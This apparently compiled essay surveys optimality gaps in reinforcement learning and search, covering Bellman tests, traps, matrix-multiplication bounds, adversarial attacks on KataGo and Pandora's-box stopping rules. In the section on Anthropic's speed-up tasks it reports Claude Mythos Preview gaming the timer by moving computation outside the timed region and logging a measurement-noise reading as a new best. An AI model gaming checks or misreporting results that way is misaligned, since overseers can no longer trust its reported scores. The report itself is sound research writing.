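This is a weighted sum of the agent's current values plus a constant. The agent has only $v$ unknown weights to learn, but the weights encode the solution to the formula, so learning them means solving it.

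This version has no time limit. In the full construction, an episode ends when the agent reaches $w^*$ or has made $H$ flips. After $l$ flips it then receives a reward of 1 with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{l + D}{H + v}\right)^r.$$

Each correct flip raises $l$ by 1 and lowers $D$ by 1, so the best return has the same form in every state, a polynomial of degree $r$ in the values of $w^*$ that about $2v^r$ features can express. With 100 variables, $r = 3$ and a limit of a million flips, an agent that goes straight to the solution receives the reward more than 99.9% of the time. An agent that never finds the solution receives it at most about once in a trillion episodes, so it learns practically nothing from its rewards.

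An agent with unlimited computing power would need few episodes. Before each one, it could find an assignment that satisfies every clause it has met so far and use that as its target. When it faces a clause it already knows, the target satisfies the clause and the current assignment does not, so one of the three flips brings it closer to the target. Within 100 flips it either meets a new clause or reaches the solution. If the formula has 400 clauses, the agent succeeds by its 401st episode at the latest. But finding each target means solving a 3-SAT problem with about $10^{30}$ possible assignments.

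If no assignment satisfies the formula, every reward in the MDP is 0 and every policy is optimal. An agent that has never received a reward therefore has a gap of either 0 or nearly 1. To find out which, it has to determine whether the formula has a solution.

The problem's hardness depends on the rewards being random. If the agent received the exact expected reward at the end of each episode, it could use that tiny number to calculate how far it was from the solution. Kane and colleagues also note that further assumptions can make the computation feasible, for example that the best action in each state is better than the others by a clear margin.

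The 2023 paper strengthens the result for MDPs with three actions. It shows that, if a randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, the time needed grows exponentially with a power of $d$ or of the episode length, whichever is smaller. If the algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic claimed in October 2026 are correct, they refute this hypothesis too. The 2022 theorem would still stand, because it assumes only that NP differs from RP.

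### Why a neural value function does not restore the test

An agent often trains a neural network to predict its expected return from each state. It could use these predictions in the Bellman test, but the bound on how far its return is from optimal depends on the largest one-step improvement in any state. Training reduces the average error over the states in the agent's data, so a low training error doesn't guarantee that this bound is small.

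In the two-state example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent can stay in A for a reward of 1 per step or move to B, which gives a reward of 1.2 per step. An agent that always stays collects data only from A. Its network may have zero error on that data, correctly predicting a return of 10 from A, and still predict 9 for B, where the true value is 12. Moving then seems to be worth only 8.1, so the test wrongly indicates that staying is optimal.

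Small errors matter too. If every prediction is within $e$ of the true return, the calculated improvement in a state can be wrong by up to $(1+\gamma)e$, and the bound on the gap by up to

$$\frac{(1+\gamma)\,e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, returns can be as high as 100. An error of 0.1 adds 19.9 to the bound, so the agent's return might fall short of the maximum by about a fifth of the range without the test showing it.

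To use this bound, the agent also needs to know that no state has an error above 0.1. It could search for the state with the largest error, but that is another maximisation problem, usually with many peaks, and the agent doesn't know the true returns to compare its predictions with. It could instead run its policy from 1,000 random states to estimate the share of states with errors above 0.1, but even a single such state can greatly reduce the agent's reward if the agent passes through it often.

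The network may also be too small to represent the right values. Feng and Zhong find in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* that the rules of an environment can be easier to represent than the best policy, which can in turn be easier to represent than the best expected returns. An agent may therefore have an accurate model of its environment even though no network of similar size can represent the values that the Bellman test requires.

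### Traps

An agent can try an action to learn what it does, but some actions are irreversible. A *trap* is a set of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that there are no traps.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without this assumption. They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if its optimality gap shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every environment that a computer program could describe, including random ones. This demand is modest in one respect, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its present position. For example, an agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if no agent could do better from there.

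Their theorem also assumes that, in the true environment, no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever (the No Heaven Assumption). Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen to the agent or become inaccessible to it. For example, the agent will either be destroyed or become unable to cause its own destruction.

The proof resembles the argument about a peak hidden between samples. Suppose the agent tries a course of action 50 times and then never again. Another environment could have produced the same history but give maximal reward forever after the 51st attempt. The agent has to become optimal in that environment too, so it can't stop after 50 attempts or any other number. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 459 attempts, and because it has to keep trying, it will almost certainly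 be destroyed eventually.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this ability "incapacitated". They argue that the loss would hugely reduce the capacity of an advanced agent in the real world, although they accept that the word does not suit a chess program. The theorem does not prove that every such agent ends badly, because it covers every way in which destruction can become inaccessible, including the agent finding permanent safety.

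A weaker guarantee does not help much. The agent could aim for a gap that shrinks to zero only on average over time, as Thompson sampling does by repeatedly picking one plausible environment at random and acting for a while as if it were the true one. Cohen and colleagues prove almost the same theorem for agents with this weaker guarantee. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) notes that such agents have to explore infinitely often and for long stretches.

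The agent can avoid this problem if it knows enough to rule out some environments, just as the agent in A could dismiss B without visiting it when the limit on rewards was low enough. It can also give up the guarantee that it has reached the highest possible reward. For example, one of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it, so he never found out whether he was missing something.

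A Bayesian agent makes this kind of decision by weighing probabilities. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that it will always give 0. Early on, trying the second action is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it puts the probability that the action will ever give 1 at about 1 in 103. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent then expects another attempt to lose more reward than it gains, so it keeps taking the first action. There is still about a 1% chance that the second action would eventually have earned it twice as much.

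This agent aims to be *Bayes-optimal*, which means getting the highest expected return given its beliefs. With traps, finding a Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, even if the agent has a short list of possible environments and each one is small and deterministic. To see why, take a 3-SAT formula with $m$ clauses and let the agent walk through a row of rooms, one for each variable, choosing true or false in each. There are $m$ equally likely environments, one for each clause. The agent leaves with a reward of 1 as soon as its choices satisfy its environment's clause. If it reaches the end without doing so, it falls into a trap and gets no reward.

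Until it earns the reward, the agent learns only that it has not yet done so, so its policy amounts to a single assignment of truth values to the variables. The policy's expected reward is the share of clauses that this assignment satisfies. If the formula has $m$ clauses, the maximum expected reward is 1 when the formula has a solution and at most $1 - 1/m$ otherwise. An agent that could quickly find the best policy could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

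The problem would be easy if the trap were replaced with a door back to the first room. The agent could choose true in every room on its first round and false in every room on its second. Each clause contains at least one variable or negated variable, so at least one of the two rounds would satisfy it.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot for a flying task. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. The researchers prove that in the long run Mentee gets at least as much reward as its mentor would, and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee compares Mentee only with its mentor, and if the mentor never tries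 B, Mentee may never learn how much reward B gives.

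## How far from the best possible result have learned agents turned out to be?

An agent that doesn't know an upper bound on its reward may still learn later that it missed some, if another agent earns more on the same task. The first agent fell short of the maximum by at least the difference between their results. If no other agent does better, the first may have reached the maximum, or they may all have missed the same better choice.

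### Training code that kept getting faster

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, gives each new model the same engineering task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to make it run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on tests of that model, adds results for two models released in between. If the original code takes 100 minutes, the results are:

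| Who rewrote the code | Speed-up | Minutes it now takes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 3 | 33 |
| A skilled human, in four to eight hours | about 4 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 | 2.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.91 | 1.9 |

On average, Opus 4's code therefore took about 17 times as long as it needed to. Opus 4 had all the code and could time any change, but it could not tell from its timings that a version that much faster existed. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, so nobody should expect real training runs to become 52 times faster.

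Anthropic lists this task among those with an unbounded score and gives no upper limit. Another agent could save at most 1.9 more of the original 100 minutes, but cutting the time from 1.9 minutes to 1 would raise the speed-up from 52 times to 100 times. If the reward is the speed-up, nobody knows whether Mythos Preview is close to the maximum.

Sometimes the same model can do much better with different tools. Another of Anthropic's tasks is to speed up a kernel, a routine that does heavy calculation on a chip. Opus 4.6 made the kernel 190 times faster with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Mythos Preview, a newer model, reached at best 399 times with the standard scaffold, which was still below the result Opus 4.6 had already achieved with the experimental one.

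A higher score proves a gap only if the agent earned it under the same rules. In the training-code task, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program. It moved the calculation there, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded such runs from the scores.

Chance can also produce a new record. In a separate session, Mythos Preview finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code. The program typically took 7.58 microseconds, but noise in the measurement produced one reading of 7.473 microseconds, 1.4% lower, which the model recorded as a new best.

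In one Anthropic research task, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Results were measured on a scale from the weak supervisor's own score to the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. An agent on this task can tell how far it is from the top of the scale, but the top is only the score of one model after one kind of training, so it isn't a proven upper bound. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

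To get a real upper bound on how much training code can be sped up, we would need to know the least work the calculation requires. Much of that work is matrix multiplication, and the minimum is hard to establish even for small matrices.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

The school method takes eight multiplications to multiply two 2×2 matrices, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method also works when each entry is itself a matrix. Multiplying large blocks takes much longer than adding them, so saving a multiplication is worthwhile even if it requires more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications instead of 64.

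We can treat this as a reward problem, where the reward is minus the number of multiplications. The allowed choices are *bilinear* algorithms. Each multiplication takes a weighted sum of entries of the first matrix times a weighted sum of entries of the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the products. As Rudich and Rousseau (2026), in *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers*, explain, an algorithm with $r$ multiplications is correct exactly when its weights $U$, $V$ and $W$ satisfy

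$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{r} U_{i\ell}\, V_{j\ell}\, W_{k\ell} = T_{ijk} \quad \text{for all } i, j, k.$$

Here $T_{ijk}$ is 1 if the product of entry $i$ of the first matrix and entry $j$ of the second belongs in entry $k$ of the answer, and 0 otherwise. For 4×4 matrices this gives $16^3 = 4{,}096$ equations, which a computer can check almost instantly. An agent that finds an algorithm with 48 multiplications can therefore prove that 48 are enough, but not that 47 are too few.

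In October 2022, DeepMind announced AlphaTensor, a reinforcement learning agent that searched for such algorithms by playing a one-player game in which it lost one point for every multiplication. For arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, it found algorithms that use 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices and 96 for 5×5 matrices, down from the previous 5×5 record of 98. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer found a 5×5 algorithm that uses 95, so AlphaTensor's 5×5 algorithm used at least one more multiplication than necessary.

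AlphaTensor did not get below 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score well, found an algorithm that uses 48 for complex numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. The version in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) works wherever division by 2 is possible and reduces the number of other operations to 204, but the paper does not claim that its counts are optimal.

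*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve worked on 54 sizes of matrix. It matched the best known count in 38, improved on it in 14 and did worse in two. For the 38 ties, the comparison can't show whether AlphaEvolve and its predecessors had reached the minimum or had all missed a better algorithm.

### A record that had been optimal for fifty years

In 1976, Julian Laderman published an algorithm that multiplies 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications. Nobody has since found a bilinear algorithm with fewer, despite extensive searching. One public collection contains more than 64,000 schemes with 23 multiplications. The best lower bound, proved in 2003, is only 19.

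The lower bound then rose quickly during 2026, for arithmetic modulo 2:

| Date | Multiplications proved necessary |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | 20 |
| September 2026 | 21 |
| Around the end of September 2026 | 22 |
| October 2026 | 23 |

Tomar (2026) took the last step in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*. These bounds also apply to algorithms with whole-number weights, because replacing each weight with its remainder modulo 2 gives an algorithm that works modulo 2, without adding multiplications. Laderman had therefore reached the minimum number of multiplications for this class of algorithms in 1976, but proving this took fifty years.

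Working modulo 2 makes the search finite. An algorithm with 22 multiplications has $22 \times 27 = 594$ weights, each either 0 or 1, so there are about $10^{179}$ candidates. To rule them all out, Tomar starts with the sums taken from the first matrix. There are 511 of these, since each of the nine entries is either included or left out, and at least one must be included.

Suppose we allow only first matrices for which one particular sum is 0. Every multiplication that uses this sum then gives 0, so we can drop it. Building on earlier results, Tomar shows that the restricted problem still needs at least 21 multiplications, whichever sum we choose. An algorithm with 22 multiplications can therefore drop at most one, so its 22 sums must all be different.

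That still leaves about $2 \times 10^{38}$ ways to choose 22 sums out of 511. Further restrictions of the same kind and the problem's symmetries cut this to 75,327,600 sets. An exhaustive computer search found no matching weights for the second matrix and the answer for any of these sets.

We only need to check 729 equations to verify Laderman's algorithm. Tomar's first proof took about 478,000 processor hours, or 55 years on one processor, and its certificates took up about 13 terabytes, too much to keep. A computer checked them in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify.

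To save time, Lean ran most of the checks as compiled code, and Tomar found in a small test that an outdated code library could make Lean accept a false statement. Tomar added safeguards and produced a second proof that doesn't rely on compiled code. The result comes from a recent preprint by a single author, but the Lean proofs leave much less for other mathematicians to check by hand.

Rudich and Rousseau had already proved a slightly weaker bound of 22. This rules out a 3×3 algorithm with whole-number weights that beats Strassen's when used repeatedly on blocks, since it would need 21 multiplications or fewer. AI agents wrote most of their proof, which is about a million lines long, but a human auditor only has to read the 1,000 or so lines that define the terms and state the claims.

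The proof that 23 multiplications are needed works modulo 2, where 2 equals 0, so it doesn't cover algorithms that use weights such as 1/2. If fractions are allowed, the minimum could still be anywhere from 19 to 23. The proof also doesn't cover algorithms that rely on $ab$ being equal to $ba$, which is true of numbers but not of matrices in general, so these algorithms don't work on blocks. Rudich and Rousseau mention one that multiplies 3×3 matrices of numbers with 21 multiplications. An agent that declared 23 to be the minimum would be wrong if its task allowed this method.

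For larger matrices, the known lower bounds are much weaker. *A Lower Bound of 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over F2* (2026) quotes a general formula that for two $n \times n$ matrices comes to $2n^2 + n - 3$. With the results above, this gives:

| Matrices | Fewest multiplications known | Proved to be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3×3, whole-number weights | 23 | 23 |
| 3×3, fractions allowed | 23 | at least 19 |
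| 4×4, fractions allowed | 48 | at least 33 |

An agent with the 48-multiplication algorithm can therefore tell that it is at most 15 multiplications above the minimum. Much of that difference may arise because the formula's lower bound is too low. The formula gives the exact minimum of 7 for 2×2 matrices, but only 18 for 3×3 matrices, where the true minimum with whole-number weights is 23.

Strassen's count of 49 stood for 56 years for ordinary numbers until AlphaEvolve beat it, while Laderman's 23 stood for 50 years and turned out to be the minimum for whole-number weights. An agent could not have told these cases apart by how long each record had lasted or how many people had tried to break it.

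### The exponent for large matrices

For large matrices, researchers ask how fast the number of operations grows. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the smallest number $\omega$ for which about $n^\omega$ operations are enough to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices. The school method gives an upper bound of 3, and Strassen's gives 2.807. The exponent can't be below 2 because the answer has $n^2$ entries.

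Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the best known matrix multiplication exponent only from 2.376 to about 2.371. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* lowered it slightly further and described the gain as comparable to most since 1990. An observer might have concluded that hardly any improvement remained.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is at most 2.25. If the proof is correct, it lowered the bound by more than twenty times as much as all the progress from 1990 to 2024. Doubling $n$ multiplies the number of operations by about 4.8 with an exponent of 2.25, compared with 5.2 with an exponent of 2.371. The proof was one of 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and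 used an average of three hours' worth of computing for each solution it found. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the manuscripts.

On 24 November, OpenAI claimed that no algorithm can have an exponent below 2.25, which would make the October result optimal. The argument is by contradiction. If a faster algorithm existed, networks that check lists for repeated items could be built smaller than their minimum possible size.

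Independent specialists have yet to confirm this lower bound. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Lean version covers only algorithms without division, whereas the paper's claim allows division. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's claim. If OpenAI is right, an agent with the October algorithm has an optimality gap of 0 in the exponent, and if Sun is right, the gap is 0.25.

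Meanwhile, two other researchers noticed that the November proof contains a lower bound on the size of general logic circuits, a kind of result the field had failed to obtain since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not presented the bound as a discovery of its own, and that the bound, too, still needs checking.

Even if we knew the exact exponent, we would learn little about any particular matrix size. OpenAI's bound is that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions. For 4×4 matrices this comes to 12, which is much weaker than the bound of 33 for bilinear algorithms. The October algorithm is also not known to be faster than existing ones in practice.

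### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The adversaries win by steering the game into positions where KataGo makes serious blunders, although they do not play Go well. The same approach worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without help from a computer.

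Under the usual scoring, Go has no draws, so one colour can force a win from the empty board. Suppose KataGo plays 50 games with each colour and loses 97 of the 100. At most 50 of those losses can be with the theoretically lost colour, so KataGo would have lost at least 47 of the 50 games that a perfect player would have won, which is a large gap.

KataGo's results against itself or strong humans could not have revealed this gap, since these opponents rarely led it into such positions. The experiment measures its losses against opponents designed to exploit it, so it doesn't show how often KataGo makes mistakes in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues also tested versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack, and the core weakness remained. Even if a later version beat every known adversary, that would not prove that no other could beat it.

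Such a proof exists for checkers. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions, too many to examine one by one. They used computers to work out the result under perfect play of every position with at most ten pieces, about 39 trillion positions. They then searched forward from the opening until enough lines of play reached known results to prove that each side can guarantee at least a draw.

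A program that follows this proof can't lose, however strangely its opponent plays. Go has about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions, and nobody has a comparable proof for the full-sized board.

The guarantee for checkers assumes the strongest possible opponent. Against a player who makes mistakes, a program that always draws may be missing wins, and the proof does not show how to win as often as possible. To find the highest expected reward against that player, an agent would also need to know how the player tends to make mistakes.

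### Training methods that have to guess the gap

Some training methods depend on knowing how far an agent is from the best possible return. In these methods, a teacher program generates many levels, such as mazes with different walls, and chooses which ones the agent should practise on. One popular approach selects levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. Regret is zero both on levels the agent has mastered and on impossible ones, so the agent should practise on levels where it can still improve.

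Unless the level is simple enough to solve exactly, the best return is unknown and the teacher has to estimate it. A common substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. If the agent has earned 0.2 in a maze every time, the estimated regret is $0.2 - 0.2 = 0$. But if a better route would earn 0.9, the true regret is 0.7, and the teacher has passed over a level from which the agent could learn a lot.

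The estimate can also be too high. Suppose a level gives a reward of 1 or 0 depending on a coin toss that no policy can influence. The agent's average return is 0.5 and its highest return is 1, so the estimated regret is 0.5, but the true regret is 0. The teacher would keep choosing this level although the agent can't do any better there.

In 2024, Alexander Rutherford and colleagues tested how well such estimates work. They found that the commonly used estimates correlated with how often the agent succeeded, not with true regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

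Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing training levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. A level that the agent solves with probability $p$ gets a score of $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one half. In several environments where each attempt either succeeds or fails, agents trained this way did better than those trained with the existing methods.

The teacher can estimate this score from the agent's own attempts, without knowing the best return. But the score doesn't measure regret. A maze with no exit and a maze whose exit the agent has never found both score 0, although regret is 0 in the first and as large as possible in the second.

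## When should an agent stop if it cannot know the maximum?

An agent that can't tell whether it has reached the highest possible reward can still judge whether further search is worthwhile. Search takes computing time, money or effort, which we can subtract from the reward. The agent should then stop once it expects the deduction for further search to exceed the gain, even if it is sure that better choices exist. To decide this, it needs to forecast what further search would find.

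### Pandora's box

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a basic version of this problem. An agent faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. The rewards are independent, and the agent knows the probability distribution of each. Opening box $i$ costs $c_i$. The agent may open the boxes in any order and stop at any time, keeping the largest reward it has found. It aims to maximize the expected value of that reward minus the total cost of the boxes it opened.

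If the agent already holds a reward of $z$, opening a box with reward $X$ gains it $X - z$ when $X$ is larger, and nothing otherwise. The box's *reservation value* $z_i$ is the reward in hand at which this expected gain exactly covers the cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(X_i - z_i,\, 0)\right] = c_i.$$

Weitzman proved that the best policy is to keep opening the closed box with the highest reservation value until the best reward in hand is at least as large as every remaining reservation value. The agent can calculate each box's reservation value without considering the other boxes.

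In *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) give a simplified version of an example of Weitzman's. Box A costs 15 to open and contains 55 or 100 with equal probability. Box B costs 20 and contains 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Box A is cheaper, never empty and worth more on average, but the agent should open box B first because it has the higher reservation value. Box A's is 70, because $0.5 \times (100 - 70) = 15$, and box B's is 140, because $0.2 \times (240 - 140) = 20$.

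The agent should therefore open B first, stop if it finds 240, and open A otherwise. This earns 78 on average after costs. If it opened A first, it would want to open B whatever it found in A, and would earn only 75 on average. Boxes with a small chance of a large prize are worth opening early because finding the prize ends the search and saves the cost of opening the others.

Beyhaghi and Cai describe a proof from 2016, by Kleinberg and colleagues, that no other policy can do better. The cost of opening a box equals the average amount by which its reward exceeds its reservation value. We can therefore drop the costs and instead make the agent give up this excess for every box it opens. From the box it keeps, it then gets at most the reward or the reservation value, whichever is smaller. These capped rewards are 55 or 70 for box A, and 0 or 140 for box B. The average of the larger one is

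$$0.2 \times 140 + 0.8 \times \frac{55 + 70}{2} = 78,$$

which is an upper bound on what any policy can earn after costs. Weitzman's rule reaches it, so the agent has a certificate that its way of searching is optimal. It has no certificate that its final reward is the largest in any of the boxes.

### Five draws on average

Suppose the agent can open as many identical boxes as it likes for 0.02 each, and each contains a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If it holds $z$, the next reward is higher with probability $1 - z$, and then by $(1-z)/2$ on average. The reservation value solves

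$$\frac{(1-z)^2}{2} = 0.02,$$

so $z = 0.8$. One draw in five reaches this level, so the search takes five draws on average and costs 0.1. The agent ends up with an average reward of 0.9, or 0.8 after costs. When it stops, it knows that higher rewards are available. With 0.9 in hand, though, another draw would gain it only 0.005 on average for a cost of 0.02.

Weitzman's formula can also account for a risk that opening a box ends the search and wipes out all rewards. If each box carries a 1% risk of this, the reservation value falls from 0.8 to about 0.76, because continuing now puts the reward the agent already has at risk.

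### When the forecast is wrong

Now suppose that each draw also has a 1% chance of giving a reward of 10, and the agent doesn't know this. It still stops once it finds a reward of at least 0.8. If it has found 0.8, another draw would gain it at least $0.01 \times (10 - 0.8) = 0.092$ on average, for a cost of 0.02. The correct reservation value is $10 - 0.02/0.01 = 8$, so the agent should keep drawing until it finds a 10. That takes 100 draws on average and earns an average of 8 after costs, while stopping at 0.8 or more earns about 1.24.

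The agent is unlikely to notice its mistake, because about 95% of the time it stops before seeing a 10. A reservation value depends only on how often the reward exceeds it and by how much, and an agent that has drawn a few ordinary rewards has very little data on exceptional ones.

The agent can also make the opposite mistake and search too long. Suppose it expects a prize of 10 that doesn't exist and never finds a reward above 8. After 300 draws it has spent 6, and it will go on forever unless it revises its forecast. Adam (1999) showed in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* that for a large class of learning rules, the best policy is still to compare the reward in hand with reservation values, which the agent updates as it searches.

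*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) points out, however, that if the distribution can be anything, no stopping rule can guarantee a result within a fixed amount of what an agent that knows the distribution would earn. The agent can miss a very large but very rare reward, just as it can miss a peak that lies between its samples.

Small changes to the problem can also make the stopping decision hard to compute. Beyhaghi and Cai report that finding the best policy is NP-hard if the agent may take a box without opening it, as an employer might hire someone without an interview. The agent can still guarantee 80% of the best expected result by deciding in advance which boxes it would take unopened. If the rewards are correlated, opening one box changes the forecast for the others, and Weitzman's rule may no longer be best.

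### Reasoning models as searchers

A reasoning model writes a chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it can extend the chain or start again. Achille and Soatto treat each possible continuation as a box. Opening a box that takes $t$ more tokens (small chunks of text) incurs a penalty of $\lambda t$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty the user sets for each token. The reward is the quality of the resulting answer. A forecasting model trained on past attempts predicts the distribution of that reward.

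The model then chooses the option with the highest reservation value, which may be extending its current chain, branching from an earlier step or starting afresh. It stops when its best answer is worth at least as much as every reservation value. For example, suppose its best answer is worth 0.6. Extending the chain incurs a penalty of 0.05 and has a 30% chance of producing an answer worth 0.9, so its reservation value is $0.9 - 0.05/0.3$, or about 0.73. Starting afresh incurs a penalty of 0.25 and has a 50% chance of producing an answer worth 1, so its reservation value is $1 - 0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. The model should extend the chain and then stop, whether or not the extension has helped.

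The boxes form a tree, because a model has to write the first 512 tokens of a chain before it can write the next 512. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) studies boxes of this kind. A box's reservation value now has to include the value of the boxes behind it. Suppose writing the first 512 tokens subtracts 0.05 from the agent's payoff and never produces an answer, while writing the next 512 subtracts another 0.05 and produces an answer worth 1 half of the time. The first box then has a reservation value of 0.8, although it is always empty. In a tree, opening the available box with the highest reservation value is still optimal. But Beyhaghi and Cai report that if the agent can reach a box by several routes, finding a policy that guarantees even a small fixed share of the best result is NP-hard.

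Achille and Soatto acknowledge that their rule is guaranteed to be optimal only if the forecasts are correct and the boxes are independent. Continuations of the same chain are unlikely to be independent, since an early mistake can spoil all of them. They still expect the rule to perform well in general.

### Tests on language models

A common way to get a better response from a language model is to generate a fixed number of responses, score each with a reward model and keep the best. Kalayci and colleagues replaced the fixed number with a stopping rule. Their program rescales the scores so far, fits an exponential curve to the upper half, and uses the curve to estimate how high further responses might score. While it has few scores, it deliberately overestimates the reservation value, which is the score a response must reach for the program to stop, so that it doesn't stop too early.

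Scores vary widely between prompts, so the program also estimates the score that only 1% of the model's responses would exceed. The reward is capped at 1 for any response at or above this benchmark, so beating it adds nothing. A response one point below it gets about 0.54. The benchmark only estimates what this model usually achieves, so a far better response may exist.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the rule on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. It needed 15–35% fewer responses to reach the same quality as generating a fixed number for every prompt. When both methods generated the same number of responses on average, the stopping rule found the higher-scoring response in more than 54% of comparisons for most values of the cost parameter, counting each tie as half a win. The rule does better because it generates fewer responses for prompts where a good one turns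 up early.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests whether a language model can work out for itself when to stop. In one task, a prize is in one of three boxes. The model can name a box at once or check boxes first, but each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the factor is 0.7. Naming the most likely box at once earns 0.6 on average. Checking that box first, and naming the second most likely if the first is empty, earns 0.63 on average.

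When the researchers gave the small model Qwen3-8B the probabilities, its actions matched their optimal policy in 94% of 100 cases. Without them, its actions matched in 23%, and its average reward fell from 0.625 to 0.476. The model could do the reasoning but lacked the probabilities it needed.

In realistic tasks, the forecast has to be estimated. Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was that it could answer factual questions without looking anything up. On a scale from 0 to 1, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 0.618. Correcting it with data from other questions reduced the error to 0.029, but using the corrected forecasts raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. In a programming task, a model trained by reinforcement learning without explicit forecasts always tested a file's format before running its code, however large the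 penalty for testing. Training with forecasts raised its reward from 0.259 to 0.268.

*Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses reservation values to decide which language model should answer a question. The program starts with a cheap estimate of how well each model would do and can pay for a better one. For maths problems, the better estimate comes from reading the first 20 tokens of the model's reasoning. The table gives the reward lost by not choosing the model that did best in hindsight, plus the cost of the estimates, averaged over a range of prices. Lower figures are better.

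| Method | Maths problems | Questions with document search | Choice among over 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap estimates only | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
| Better estimates for every model | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
| Better estimates for close contenders | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
| Reservation values | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

The third method, a simple rule of thumb, did equally well on the maths problems and almost as well with over 100 models. However, the researchers had set its budget to the number of estimates that the reservation values called for, so the rule didn't determine how many estimates to make. A forecast that fitted the data more closely didn't improve the overall results.

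### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon proposed a simpler rule called *satisficing*, in which an agent searches until it finds a choice that meets a preset *aspiration level* and then stops. Some researchers also consider this rule as a safety measure. Kalayci and colleagues tested a variant in which the user sets how close a response has to be to the benchmark.

With identical boxes, Weitzman's rule is satisficing with the best possible aspiration level. For uniform rewards and a cost of 0.02 per draw, other levels give these averages:

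| Aspiration level | Draws | Reward | Reward after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
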